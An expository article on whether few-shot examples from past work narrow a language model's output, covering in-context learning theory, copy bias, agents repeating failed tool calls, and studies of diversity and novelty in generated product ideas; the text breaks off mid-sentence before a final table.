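# Few-Shot Examples from Past Studies, Novel Behaviour in Language Model Agents, and the Overfitting Analogy

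## Few-shot prompting and the argument that past examples constrain a model

Few-shot prompting means putting a small number of worked examples in a language model's prompt, before the new case. The examples often come from past work, such as winning ideas from an earlier contest, people's answers in an earlier experiment, or records of tasks that a software agent completed. They make the model's output more consistent, but the worry is that they also tie it to old patterns. Some researchers and developers compare this to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits its training data so closely that its predictions on new data get worse.

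### How a language model produces an answer

Given a prompt, a large language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the response is complete. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A prompt therefore determines a probability for every response the model could make, and these probabilities together are the model's output distribution for that prompt.

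Picking the tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, is sampling. It is the reason that one prompt can yield a different response each time. A setting, the temperature, controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The model gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

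where $T$ is the temperature. Take two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the split becomes 94% to 6%, and at 2 it becomes 67% to 33%. Near zero the likeliest token wins almost every time.

Raising the temperature used to be the obvious way to get more varied output from a language model, but several recent models no longer offer the setting. OpenAI's guide to its newest models, *Using GPT-6.2*, tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the same change for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Developers who want varied output from these models therefore depend more on what they write in the prompt.

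### Examples in the prompt

Here is an invented prompt of the kind at issue:

> Suggest one new product for college students that could sell for under $50.
>
> These ideas scored well in earlier years:
> 1. A laundry basket that folds flat and slides under a dorm bed.
> 2. A shelf that clips to a bunk bed frame.
> 3. A desk lamp with a drawer in its base.
>
> This year's customers are students who live with their parents and commute.

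This is a few-shot prompt because it includes the three ideas as examples. A zero-shot prompt would contain the request without any examples. If the ideas change the model's response, the change is due to in-context learning, in which the content of the prompt changes the model's behaviour but not its weights, the numbers it acquired in training.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularised these terms in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3. They tested the model with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. They meant the term "in-context learning" to cover both a model that learns something new from the examples and one that only recognises a pattern from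 its training.

Fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a model, changes its weights by continuing the training on new data. Brown and colleagues say this usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. It can involve far more. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues assembled 2.9 million responses from 210 past experiments. The same material can often be used for prompting or fine-tuning. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) uses records of decision problems as prompt text in one method and as training data in the other.

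The worry about past examples is that they constrain a model more than the same prompt would without them. Few-shot prompting was introduced partly to avoid narrowness, but the narrowness in question was that of fine-tuned models. Brown and colleagues listed a lower risk of learning "an overly narrow distribution" among its advantages, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise warns that fine-tuning can make a model lose general knowledge, while prompting preserves its broad abilities. These comparisons with fine-tuning do not settle the worry, because examples could well constrain a model less than fine-tuning does and still constrain it more than a prompt without examples.

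People add examples to prompts mainly because they work. In Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples*, a developer wants a phone's technical specifications in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with every label in lower case. A single example in that style produces the lower-case labels. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and says a few good ones improve accuracy and consistency.

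The same guides briefly raise the concern that examples can constrain a model. Anthropic asks for examples that vary enough to keep the model from picking up "unintended patterns", and OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* asks for a diverse range of inputs. Google Cloud warns that too many examples can make the model "overfit", but it doesn't specify how many is too many or report an experiment. More recent advice is less enthusiastic about examples. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends cutting repeated ones and keeping those that "encode a product requirement or correct a measured gap". The guide reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal tests on coding agents. Its advice on leaner prompts also covers instructions and tool descriptions, so the gain is weak evidence about examples in particular.

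### Where the examples come from

Much of the work on past examples concerns LLM agents, which are large language models that take actions over several steps or play decision makers in a simulation. Engineers tend to use the term more narrowly, as in Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, where agents are "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The simplest use of past examples, though, involves a single request and no agent.

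That use is idea generation. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, started from an innovation contest in a 2021 MBA course, where 50 students proposed physical products for college students at $50 or less. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same assignment and collected 100 ideas, then collected another 100 using a prompt that included six ideas that had scored well in earlier runs of the course. The invented prompt above is a smaller version of this second condition, except that it also changes the customer.

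Social scientists and market researchers put past data into the prompts of simulated participants, which are LLM agents that answer as human subjects would. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a common method in which a person fills in a long survey, and the model receives the transcript and predicts how that person would answer further questions. Other researchers process the data first. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had one model read records of earlier economic games and score each player from 0 to 10 on particular traits. A second model used these scores to simulate players in games with different rules. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) used earlier data only to choose and weight short descriptions of how a person reasons, so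 no past answer appears in the prompt. Only the survey transcript is strictly a set of examples, but the concern that past examples constrain a model also applies to scores and descriptions to the extent that they preserve something peculiar to the earlier experiment.

Tool-using agents draw on records of earlier tasks. Such a record is a trajectory: the sequence of the agent's actions and of the observations that came back, usually with the model's written reasoning in between. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, write the agent's next step as

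$$r_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid c, h_t)$$

Here $r$ is a piece of reasoning, $a$ is an action, and $\sim$ means that the software samples both from the model's output distribution. The context $c$ holds the instructions, the task and the examples, and $h_t$ is the trajectory so far. In the simplest version of the method, whole trajectories from similar tasks stay in $c$ throughout, so any influence they have applies at every step. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, let the agent build its own collection of examples. Only successful trajectories go into a database, and the agent retrieves the most relevant ones as it works. Later successes therefore come from an agent that already had earlier ones in its prompt.

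### The argument in four premises

The case against past examples runs as follows.

1. Examples pull the output distribution towards themselves.
2. The pull narrows the range of outputs and does not merely move it.
3. Examples from past work carry patterns that need not hold in the new case.
4. The model does not set the examples aside when the case has changed.

Therefore an agent with past examples in its prompt is less able to produce novel behaviour.

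In the invented prompt, all three ideas save space in a small dormitory room. If the argument is right, the model will propose more space-saving products than it otherwise would, and fewer kinds of product overall. It will do so even though the last line mentions that the students live with their parents, where they may not be short of space.

In the conclusion, "less able" means that novel responses become less probable while the examples are in the prompt. The effect is not permanent, because the model's weights are unchanged and deleting the examples restores the old output distribution. Novelty is also relative to a reference set. If that set is the examples themselves, the conclusion nearly restates the first premise, since responses that resemble the examples more are less novel by that measure. The conclusion is more interesting when novelty is measured against something else, such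 as the products already on sale or the answers people gave in the past.

To support premise 1, a researcher would collect many responses to the same request, some with the examples and some without, and measure how closely each response resembles the examples. Repeating the test with three ideas about food instead of the three about storage would make it much stronger. If the responses turn to food, the content of the examples influenced them. Otherwise, any difference between responses with and without examples is more likely due to some other feature of the longer prompt. The researcher also has to measure similarity in theme separately from similarity in form, because the argument is about the shared theme of saving space. The three storage ideas also share a form, a short phrase that names an object and its special feature, and most people who add examples want the model to copy that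 form.

Premise 2 is easy to confuse with premise 1. Suppose that product ideas come in four kinds, with these made-up probabilities:

| Prompt | Storage | Study aids | Food and drink | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Examples that move the output | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Examples that narrow the output | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Storage ideas are four times as likely in the second row as in the first, which satisfies premise 1. But the ideas are equally varied, since two drawn at random are of the same kind 30% of the time in both rows. In the third row that figure is 73%. To support premise 2, researchers therefore have to measure diversity, meaning how much the responses in a set differ from one another, using the same model, sampling settings and number of responses in each condition. Examples could also increase diversity, because a varied set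 might lead the model to kinds of product it would seldom propose unaided. In that case the problem would be the choice of examples rather than their use.

Premise 3 is about the examples and the world, so no experiment on a model alone can establish it. Manning and Horton illustrate this with a hypothetical dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. Players offer between $6 and $9 when the sum is $20, and $1 or $2 when it is $5. The rule "offer between $6 and $9" fits the first game but is impossible to follow in the second, while "offer somewhat less than half" fits both. A researcher cannot tell from the $20 data alone which rule will carry over. Holding back some of the $20 offers for a test does not help, because those offers come from the same game. The researcher needs data from a different data-generating process, meaning another setting,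 population or procedure. For the product prompt, this would mean asking commuting students what they would buy.

Premise 4 is probably the most important, since the other three would be fairly harmless if a model dropped the old pattern whenever it stopped applying. Testing it requires a case where the old pattern fails and a prompt that gives the model some way to tell. Without the line about commuting, for example, suggesting another piece of dormitory storage would be sensible, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote the prompt. The researcher then compares responses with and without the examples. If the responses are worse with the examples, that supports the premise. The result may well differ between an older model and a current one, so a finding for one model can't be assumed to hold for the next. It may also depend on the instructions. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research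 and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), the prompt for each simulated participant includes an instruction to use the person's earlier answers "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". Running the same prompt with and without that instruction, on questions where the earlier answers are a poor guide, would show whether it helps.

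## How examples in a prompt change the output distribution

Researchers have two main explanations of why examples would make similar responses more probable, as premise 1 claims. One is that the examples are evidence about what kind of text should come next, and the other is that parts of the model copy tokens already in the prompt. Both can be true, but evidence about the kind of text would mostly make a response resemble the examples in theme and form, while copying would make its wording similar.

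### Examples as evidence about a hidden pattern

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) explains the effect of examples through the documents that a model learns from. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer which pattern the text follows. If a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", the two complete sentences are evidence for the biographical pattern. "Polish" therefore becomes the most likely next word, although the prompt contains no instruction to give a nationality.

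Let $P(k)$ be the prior probability of pattern $k$, meaning its probability before the model has any examples. Let $P(x_i \mid k)$ be the likelihood of example $x_i$, meaning how probable that example is if the text follows pattern $k$. If the examples are independent of one another given the pattern, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of the pattern after $n$ examples:

$$P(k \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = \frac{P(k)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid k)}{\sum_j P(j)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid j)}$$

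The probability of a response $y$ is then an average over the patterns, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_k P(y \mid k)\, P(k \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose that a request for student products could be the start of a list of mostly storage ideas (prior 0.6), mostly study aids (0.3) or mostly travel products (0.1). A storage idea has a likelihood of 0.8 in the storage list, 0.2 in the study list and 0.1 in the travel list. After three storage ideas, the numerators are 0.6 × 0.8³ = 0.3072 for the storage list, 0.3 × 0.2³ = 0.0024 for the study list and 0.1 × 0.1³ = 0.0001 for the travel list. Dividing each by their sum, 0.3097, gives the last row of this table:

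| Storage ideas in the prompt | Storage list | Study list | Travel list | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.30 bits |
| 1 | 87.3% | 10.9% | 1.8% | 0.63 bits |
| 2 | 96.7% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.22 bits |
| 3 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.03% | 0.07 bits |

Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one pattern is certain and 1.58 bits when three patterns are equally likely. Here, three examples remove nearly all the uncertainty and make the travel list about 300 times less probable.

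The responses change much less. The probability that the next idea is about storage rises from 55% to 80%, and more storage examples could hardly raise it further, because one in five ideas on a storage list is about something else. So even when examples make one pattern almost certain, the responses can still vary if the pattern itself is varied.

To see how examples could widen the output, add a fourth pattern, a varied list in which every kind of idea is equally common. Give it a prior of 10% and shrink the other priors in proportion. The model now has these patterns to choose from:

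| Pattern | Prior | Storage | Study aids | Food and drink | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage list | 54% | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Study list | 27% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 5% |
| Travel list | 9% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Varied list | 10% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The two formulas then give these probabilities for the next idea, with rounding:

| Examples in the prompt | Storage | Study aids | Food and drink | Travel | Chance that two responses are of the same kind |
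|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 37% |
| Three storage ideas | 79% | 11% | 5% | 5% | 64% |
| One storage idea, one study aid, one travel product | 41% | 32% | 11% | 17% | 31% |

Using three storage ideas as examples narrows the output. The mixed set raises the probability of the varied list from 10% to 25%, which makes the output more varied than it was without examples and makes food and drink more likely, although none of the examples is about food. Whether a real model behaves like this depends on the patterns it learned in training and their prior probabilities, which nobody can look up directly.

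The account also implies a limit on novelty. If a pattern has a prior of zero, its posterior stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains. Xie and colleagues assume that the model already learned the pattern behind the examples in training. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) makes the same point about tasks that never appeared in training, but suggests that an agent may be able to complete such a task by chaining together subtasks it knows. Similarly, a product idea could be a new combination of familiar things.

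### How well this account fits real models

Xie and colleagues proved their result for an idealised model of text and tested it on small networks trained on synthetic data. Even in those networks, a prompt without examples sometimes did better than one with them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models, but the account fits them only partially.

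*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) tracked how the predictions of several open models changed as the number of examples grew. When the Falcon models judged whether a text was positive or negative, the entropy of their answers fell as examples were added, and it was higher when the examples had random answers. Both results are expected if the examples are evidence. However, examples nearer the end of the prompt had more influence, whereas order makes no difference in the formula above, because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

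*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) asked models to state their probabilities as evidence came in. The models generally violated Bayes' rule, but those that could reason at length and run code came close to the correct answers, even in problems with no exact solution. This tests deliberate calculation, and a model could pass it and still give too much weight to three storage ideas in its prompt when someone asks it for a product. The Bayesian account therefore probably predicts the direction in which examples move the output better than it predicts the size of the effect.

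The effect of examples also depends on how varied the output was without them. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), researchers gave models an open request, such as to think of a food, and then wrote the start of the answer themselves, on a specific topic. In a base model, which has only learned to predict text, this lowered the entropy, or uncertainty, of each next token. In a post-trained model, which has had further training to act as an assistant, an opening on an unexpected topic raised it, probably because the model already strongly favoured a particular topic before it began to answer. The study didn't test examples or measure variety across whole responses. But if an assistant's output is already narrow without examples, adding some could replace one narrow range with another and leave diversity about the same.

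### Copying from the prompt

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. The layers contain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a repeated sequence. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A now occurs again, these induction heads make B more probable:

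$$[A][B] \dots [A] \rightarrow [B]$$

This requires two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer adds information about each token to the position after it, so B's position records that A came before. At the second A, the head in the later layer attends mostly to the position with that record and raises the score of the token there, B.

In the invented prompt about student products, one example is a laundry basket that "slides under a dorm bed". If the model's new idea also contains "slides under a", induction heads would make "dorm" a more probable next word, even though this year's customers live with their parents. Olsson and colleagues also describe a looser form of copying, in which text similar to an earlier passage gets a similar continuation. This could carry over a theme as well as a phrase.

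Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. Switching off these heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) have since corrected this suggestion in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. They disabled different heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that few-shot accuracy depended mostly on function-vector heads, whose activity encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding that activity to a model's computation can make it perform the task with no examples in the prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while keeping the main function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as disabling heads at random.

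The earlier result differed partly because Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads matter for that in all but the smallest models. So few-shot prompting in larger models seems to work mainly through a representation of the task, which is closer to the idea of a hidden pattern than to literal copying. The examples can still do harm, since a representation of "products that save space in a dormitory" would pull ideas towards storage even if the model repeated no words from the examples.

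Copying can also cause mistakes. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, define copy bias as giving a wrong answer that is also the answer to one of the examples. In one of their tasks the model has to count vowels, and the examples pair New York with 2 and Lyon with 1. The right answer for Florida is 3, so an answer of 1 or 2 would be a copying error. On three other tasks, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, most of the errors made by GPT2-Small, Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B were copies. Removing a small set of neurons that promoted copying improved results on a wide range of tasks, which suggests that copying had kept the models from giving answers they were capable of. These models are old and small, however, and Ali and colleagues say smaller models are particularly prone to copy bias.

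### Repeating a call that has just failed

Users usually put past examples in a prompt because the examples were good, so a model that imitates them may only be doing what the user seems to want. An experiment with failed examples can separate the effect of having a text in the prompt from the effect of recommending it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) did this with tool calls, the short commands through which an agent uses software. When a call fails, the usual practice is to leave it in the record, add the error message and let the agent continue. One would expect this to make the agent less likely to repeat the call.

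Gumaan built a simulated office with 12 tools for jobs such as finding contacts and adding calendar events. Each test stopped an agent at a point where it was about to act. The failing call was a slightly altered version of the correct one, with an argument missing or a date in the wrong format, for instance. Gumaan then measured the probability that the model would write that call before the attempt, and again after the record included the call and its error message. All six models had already had training to follow instructions:

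| Model | Parameters | Probability of the failed call, before | Probability of the failed call, after | Exact repeats, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 billion | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36 billion | 12% | 75% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 billion | 1% | 60% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 billion | 1% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 billion | 5% | 48% | 27% |

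The "before" and "after" columns compare the failed call with three alternatives, one of them correct. On average, the failed call's share rose from 6% to 54%. The last column gives the proportion of cases in which the model would repeat the failed call word for word if it always chose the most likely token. This averaged 19%, up from zero before the failure.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that only acknowledged the call. Let $C$ be the record before the attempt and $a$ the call. The total change in the log-probability of $a$ splits into two parts:

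$$\underbrace{\log P(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral}) - \log P(a \mid C)}_{\text{effect of the call being present}} + \underbrace{\log P(a \mid C, a, \text{error}) - \log P(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})}_{\text{effect of marking it as failed}}$$

The presence of the call accounted for 83% of the total. Marking it as failed made a repeat slightly more likely still, perhaps because the error message named the tool and the argument again. It also made little difference whether the message reported failure or success. In five of the six models, the gap between those two versions was less than one nat, against an average total effect of about 17 nats. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.)

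Gumaan repeated the test on program repair, using the three smallest models and real error messages from the Python interpreter. The error messages did push the models slightly away from the faulty program, but having the program in the record had a far larger effect.

Copying also raised the probability of the correct call, which looks like the failed call, but by much less, so the balance shifted towards the mistake.

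An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect on these probabilities, but replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the rise. The same approach would be worth trying with past successes, since a sentence about why a product sold well might be safer than the original pitch. This could reduce the copying of words, but the output might still stay close to the pitch's theme.

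Deleting failures from the record altogether made repeated mistakes more common. Gumaan had Qwen2.5-0.5B work through 24 tasks on its own, always choosing the most likely token. With the standard record, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated earlier failures. When the software deleted each failure, the figure rose to 80%, because the model returned to the situation that had produced the mistake and made it again. An agent that samples its tokens at random would repeat its mistakes less consistently.

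The main weakness of this evidence is that the models are small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Within each model family, the larger versions showed a weaker effect. A straight-line projection has the effect vanishing at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan argues against relying on the projection. The experiments establish that a model can become more likely to repeat text in its prompt even when nothing recommends that text, but not that a current large model would do so.

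### Format and content

Examples show a model what an answer should look like and which answers go with which inputs. If models picked up only the first, past examples would be a fairly safe way to get consistent output. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, seemed to find that models do something close to this. They gave 12 models 16 examples each from classification and multiple-choice tasks, and replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. It often fell further when they took the example inputs from unrelated text (3 to 16 points). With the usual way of prompting, the drop was also often larger when they replaced the possible answers with random English words (5 to 16 points). They concluded that examples mainly convey the format, the possible answers and the kind of input to expect.

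When Kossen and colleagues repeated the random-answer experiment, random answers made a model's predictions worse in nearly every case where it could do the task at all. They suggest several reasons why this did not show up in the earlier study. That study measured only whether the top answer was right, not how much probability the model gave it. It also used a fixed set of 16 examples, and the damage grows with more examples. Only one of its models had over 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more strongly. In another test, models learned to tell which of two researchers had written a private message, which they could not have known from training. But when the examples contradicted associations from training, for instance by reversing the usual labels, performance levelled off and the models never fully adopted the new rule.

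Models seem to copy the format of the examples whether or not the content is right. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested two models that take audio as input. Shuffling the answers among the examples did not affect how often the models used the required format, but it made their speech transcription worse.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) separates the effect of examples on the form of an answer from their effect on the judgement it expresses. The task was to label text as positive or negative, and the examples used the labels "very positive" and "very negative". Without examples, three base models almost never began their answers with "very". With them, the probability of "very" was between 74% and 98%, whichever sentiment the examples favoured. One-sided examples also biased the word that came next. The models gave "positive" a probability of 80–86% when every example was "very positive",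 but only 5–17% when every example was "very negative".

Liu's other results are more worrying for anyone who wants a response that isn't among the examples. Six base models were asked whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. With a balanced set of eight examples, they classified 51–86% of dog descriptions correctly. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", accuracy on them fell to 12% or less. Liu then replaced the labels with five nonsense words. The four models tested gave those words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%.

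Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account because assorted nonsense should give a model no information about the task, but that seems too strong. "The answer is one of these odd words" is itself a pattern, and a model that had learned such patterns would respond in much this way. Liu also found that the middle layers of two models encoded the right answer before later layers overrode it. This concerns how the models compute their answers, while the Bayesian account concerns their output probabilities. The more important limitation is that most of these tests used base models. A chat-tuned Llama model, given the prompt format it was trained on, showed a gap of only 18 points between balanced and one-sided examples, and a similar Qwen model did better with the one-sided examples.

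Larger models also follow the content of examples, even when the instructions contradict it. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, had models classify political texts using written definitions and examples retrieved for their similarity to each new text. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.81 out of 1 on reports of political violence in Pakistan. Its score fell to 0.43 when the researchers switched the labels on the examples but kept the correct definitions, and only slightly further, to 0.40, when they also removed the definitions.

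Copying the neighbours' answers would also explain most of the benefit of the correct examples. On the two tasks where examples helped most, Mishra and colleagues chose the most common label among the retrieved examples, without using a language model. This achieved 74–93% of the improvement that the examples gave the smaller Mistral-7B.

Even one example can distort the balance of a model's answers. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) used tasks in which a model decides how two sentences are logically related. On one dataset, the answers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 matched the true proportions better with no example than with any single example. The example's label had no significant effect on a Mistral model's performance, so the result doesn't hold for every model.

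### What these mechanisms predict

The evidence for premise 1 is good, though much of it comes from small models and from tasks with a short list of possible answers. If the same mechanisms operate when people ask a model for ideas, examples should make the form of the output more consistent in almost every case. For instance, a prompt containing three product ideas written as short phrases should produce more short phrases, even if the products have nothing in common.

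When the examples in a prompt are similar, rare responses should become rarer, but this would be hard to notice from a few outputs. In the four-pattern example above, three storage ideas reduce the probability of a travel product from 13% to 5%. A single response would probably not be a travel product in either case, but the chance of getting at least one travel product in ten independent responses falls from 75% to 41%.

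How alike the examples are should matter at least as much as how many there are. The two explanations differ on how a varied set would affect ideas that none of the examples contain. Such ideas could become more likely if the model infers that it is continuing a varied list, as food and drink did in the calculation, but not if it mostly copies, just as assorted nonsense labels did not bring back the answer "dog". Liu's result may not apply here, because classification has a fixed set of answers and a request for ideas does not. Comparing a uniform set of examples, a varied set of the same size and no examples would help show which effect is stronger.

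## Stability, diversity, novelty and quality in generated ideas

Premise 2 is that examples narrow a model's output as well as shift it. Idea generation is a good test of this because researchers can collect hundreds of responses to one request and compare them. But the results are easy to misread, because examples can make ideas better without making them more varied, and a prompt can produce ideas that are new to the market but all alike.

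### Four properties of generated ideas

Stability is how little the output changes when someone runs the same prompt again. It is always the stability of some particular feature, such as the number of ideas in a response or their average score. If that feature takes the values $m_1, \dots, m_R$ in $R$ runs, with an average of $\bar m$, its standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(m_r - \bar m)^2}$$

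and a lower value means a more stable output.

Quality is how good a stated judge thinks an idea is. Terwiesch and colleagues asked college-age Americans whether they would buy each product. They scored the five possible answers as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and averaged the scores from about 20 people to get each idea's purchase intent.

Novelty is how much an idea differs from a stated reference set. Terwiesch and colleagues asked another group of people how novel each idea was "relative to other products you have seen", so the reference set was whatever products those people remembered. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used software to measure how far ideas were from a reference set of ideas that models gave in response to plain requests.

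Diversity is a property of a whole set of ideas, and researchers usually measure it with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two ideas is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if the ideas have little in common. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, define the distance $d_{ij}$ between two ideas as 1 minus their similarity, and the diversity of a set of $n$ ideas as the average distance over all pairs:

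$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

A hypothetical example shows that each property can change without the others. Suppose a campus shop already sells storage and lighting. Five prompts each run twice and produce four ideas per run. An idea counts as novel if the shop sells nothing of its kind, and diversity is the share of idea pairs that contain two different kinds.

| Prompt | Kinds of idea in each run | Average purchase intent, first and second run | Diversity | Novelty | Quality | Gap between runs |
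|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | storage, lighting, food, travel | 49%, 51% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 2 points |
| B | storage, storage, food, food | 49%, 51% | 67% | 50% | 50% | 2 points |
| C | clothing, exercise, food, travel | 49%, 51% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 2 points |
| D | storage, lighting, food, travel | 59%, 61% | 100% | 50% | 60% | 2 points |
| E | storage, lighting, food, travel | 40%, 60% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 20 points |

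Compared with prompt A, prompt B is worse only in diversity, C is better only in novelty, D is better only in quality, and E is worse only in stability. In a real study, Carichon and colleagues added surprising adjectives to design tasks, and the ideas became more novel but less diverse.

It also matters whether the set is one response or a pool of responses from many runs. Prompt A gives a varied list, but the mix is the same in every run. If a hundred companies used it, their combined lists would contain only the same four kinds of product that each list already has.

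The diversity formula cannot detect a move. Scale every embedding to a length of 1 and let $\bar u$ be the average of the $n$ scaled embeddings. The average similarity over all pairs is then

$$\bar c = \frac{n\,|\bar u|^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

so it depends on the length of $\bar u$ but not on its direction. The direction reflects what the ideas are about. If examples turn a pool of travel products into an equally varied pool of storage products, the direction changes and the length stays the same. If they produce a pool of nearly identical products, the length approaches 1.

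### Six winning ideas in GPT-4's prompt

Terwiesch and colleagues compared their two pools of GPT-4 ideas with each other and with 200 randomly chosen student ideas. They generated one pool with six high-scoring student ideas in the prompt and the other without them, using the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Both prompts asked for ten ideas at a time, each 40 to 80 words long, but the few-shot prompt also presented the six examples as "well received ideas for inspiration". The researchers read the few-shot ideas to make sure that none was a lightly edited copy of an example.

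| | Students | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, six examples | *p*, between the GPT-4 pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 | |
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% | .057 |
| Ideas among the 40 best | 5 | 15 | 20 | |
| Average novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% | .431 |
| Average similarity of pairs | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 | .036 |

Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the examples had no effect. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if *p* is below .05.

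The examples may well have improved the ideas. The estimated gain in purchase intent is 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 6.0). The few-shot pool also had five more of the top 40 ideas than the other pool, but a gap that size would often arise by chance between two pools of 100.

The evidence that examples reduce novelty is weaker than the paper's discussion suggests. Terwiesch and colleagues write that the examples may have "anchored" GPT-4 to familiar patterns, because the few-shot ideas fell further below the students' ideas in novelty than the zero-shot ideas did. Compared directly, the two GPT-4 pools differed by about half a point, with a confidence interval from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 1.7. So the experiment didn't find that examples reduced novelty, although it can't rule out a modest loss.

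The diversity result supports premise 2, but the effect is small. The six examples raised the average similarity by 0.014, about 7% of the gap between GPT-4 without examples and the students.

Embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning, so the examples could have made GPT-4's ideas look more alike just by making its phrasing more uniform. To check for this kind of problem, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite all 400 ideas in one neutral style. The difference in similarity between the zero-shot pool and the students' pool fell from 0.193 to 0.154, and the difference between the few-shot pool and the students' pool fell from 0.207 to 0.186. The difference between the two GPT-4 pools therefore grew from 0.014 to 0.032. This suggests that uniform wording doesn't explain the narrowing, and differences in style may have hidden part of it.

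A more serious weakness is that the experiment used only one set of six examples and one pool of ideas per prompt. Without repeated pools, it did not measure stability and cannot show whether a second pool from the same zero-shot prompt would also have differed from the first by 0.014. GPT-4 also received shortened versions of its earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them, so the ideas in a pool influenced one another, but the significance test treats them as independent. The six examples were all past favourites, which may have had more in common than six ideas picked at random.

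The choice of model made far more difference than the examples did. Terwiesch and colleagues gave the zero-shot task to newer models and reported diversity as 1 minus average similarity:

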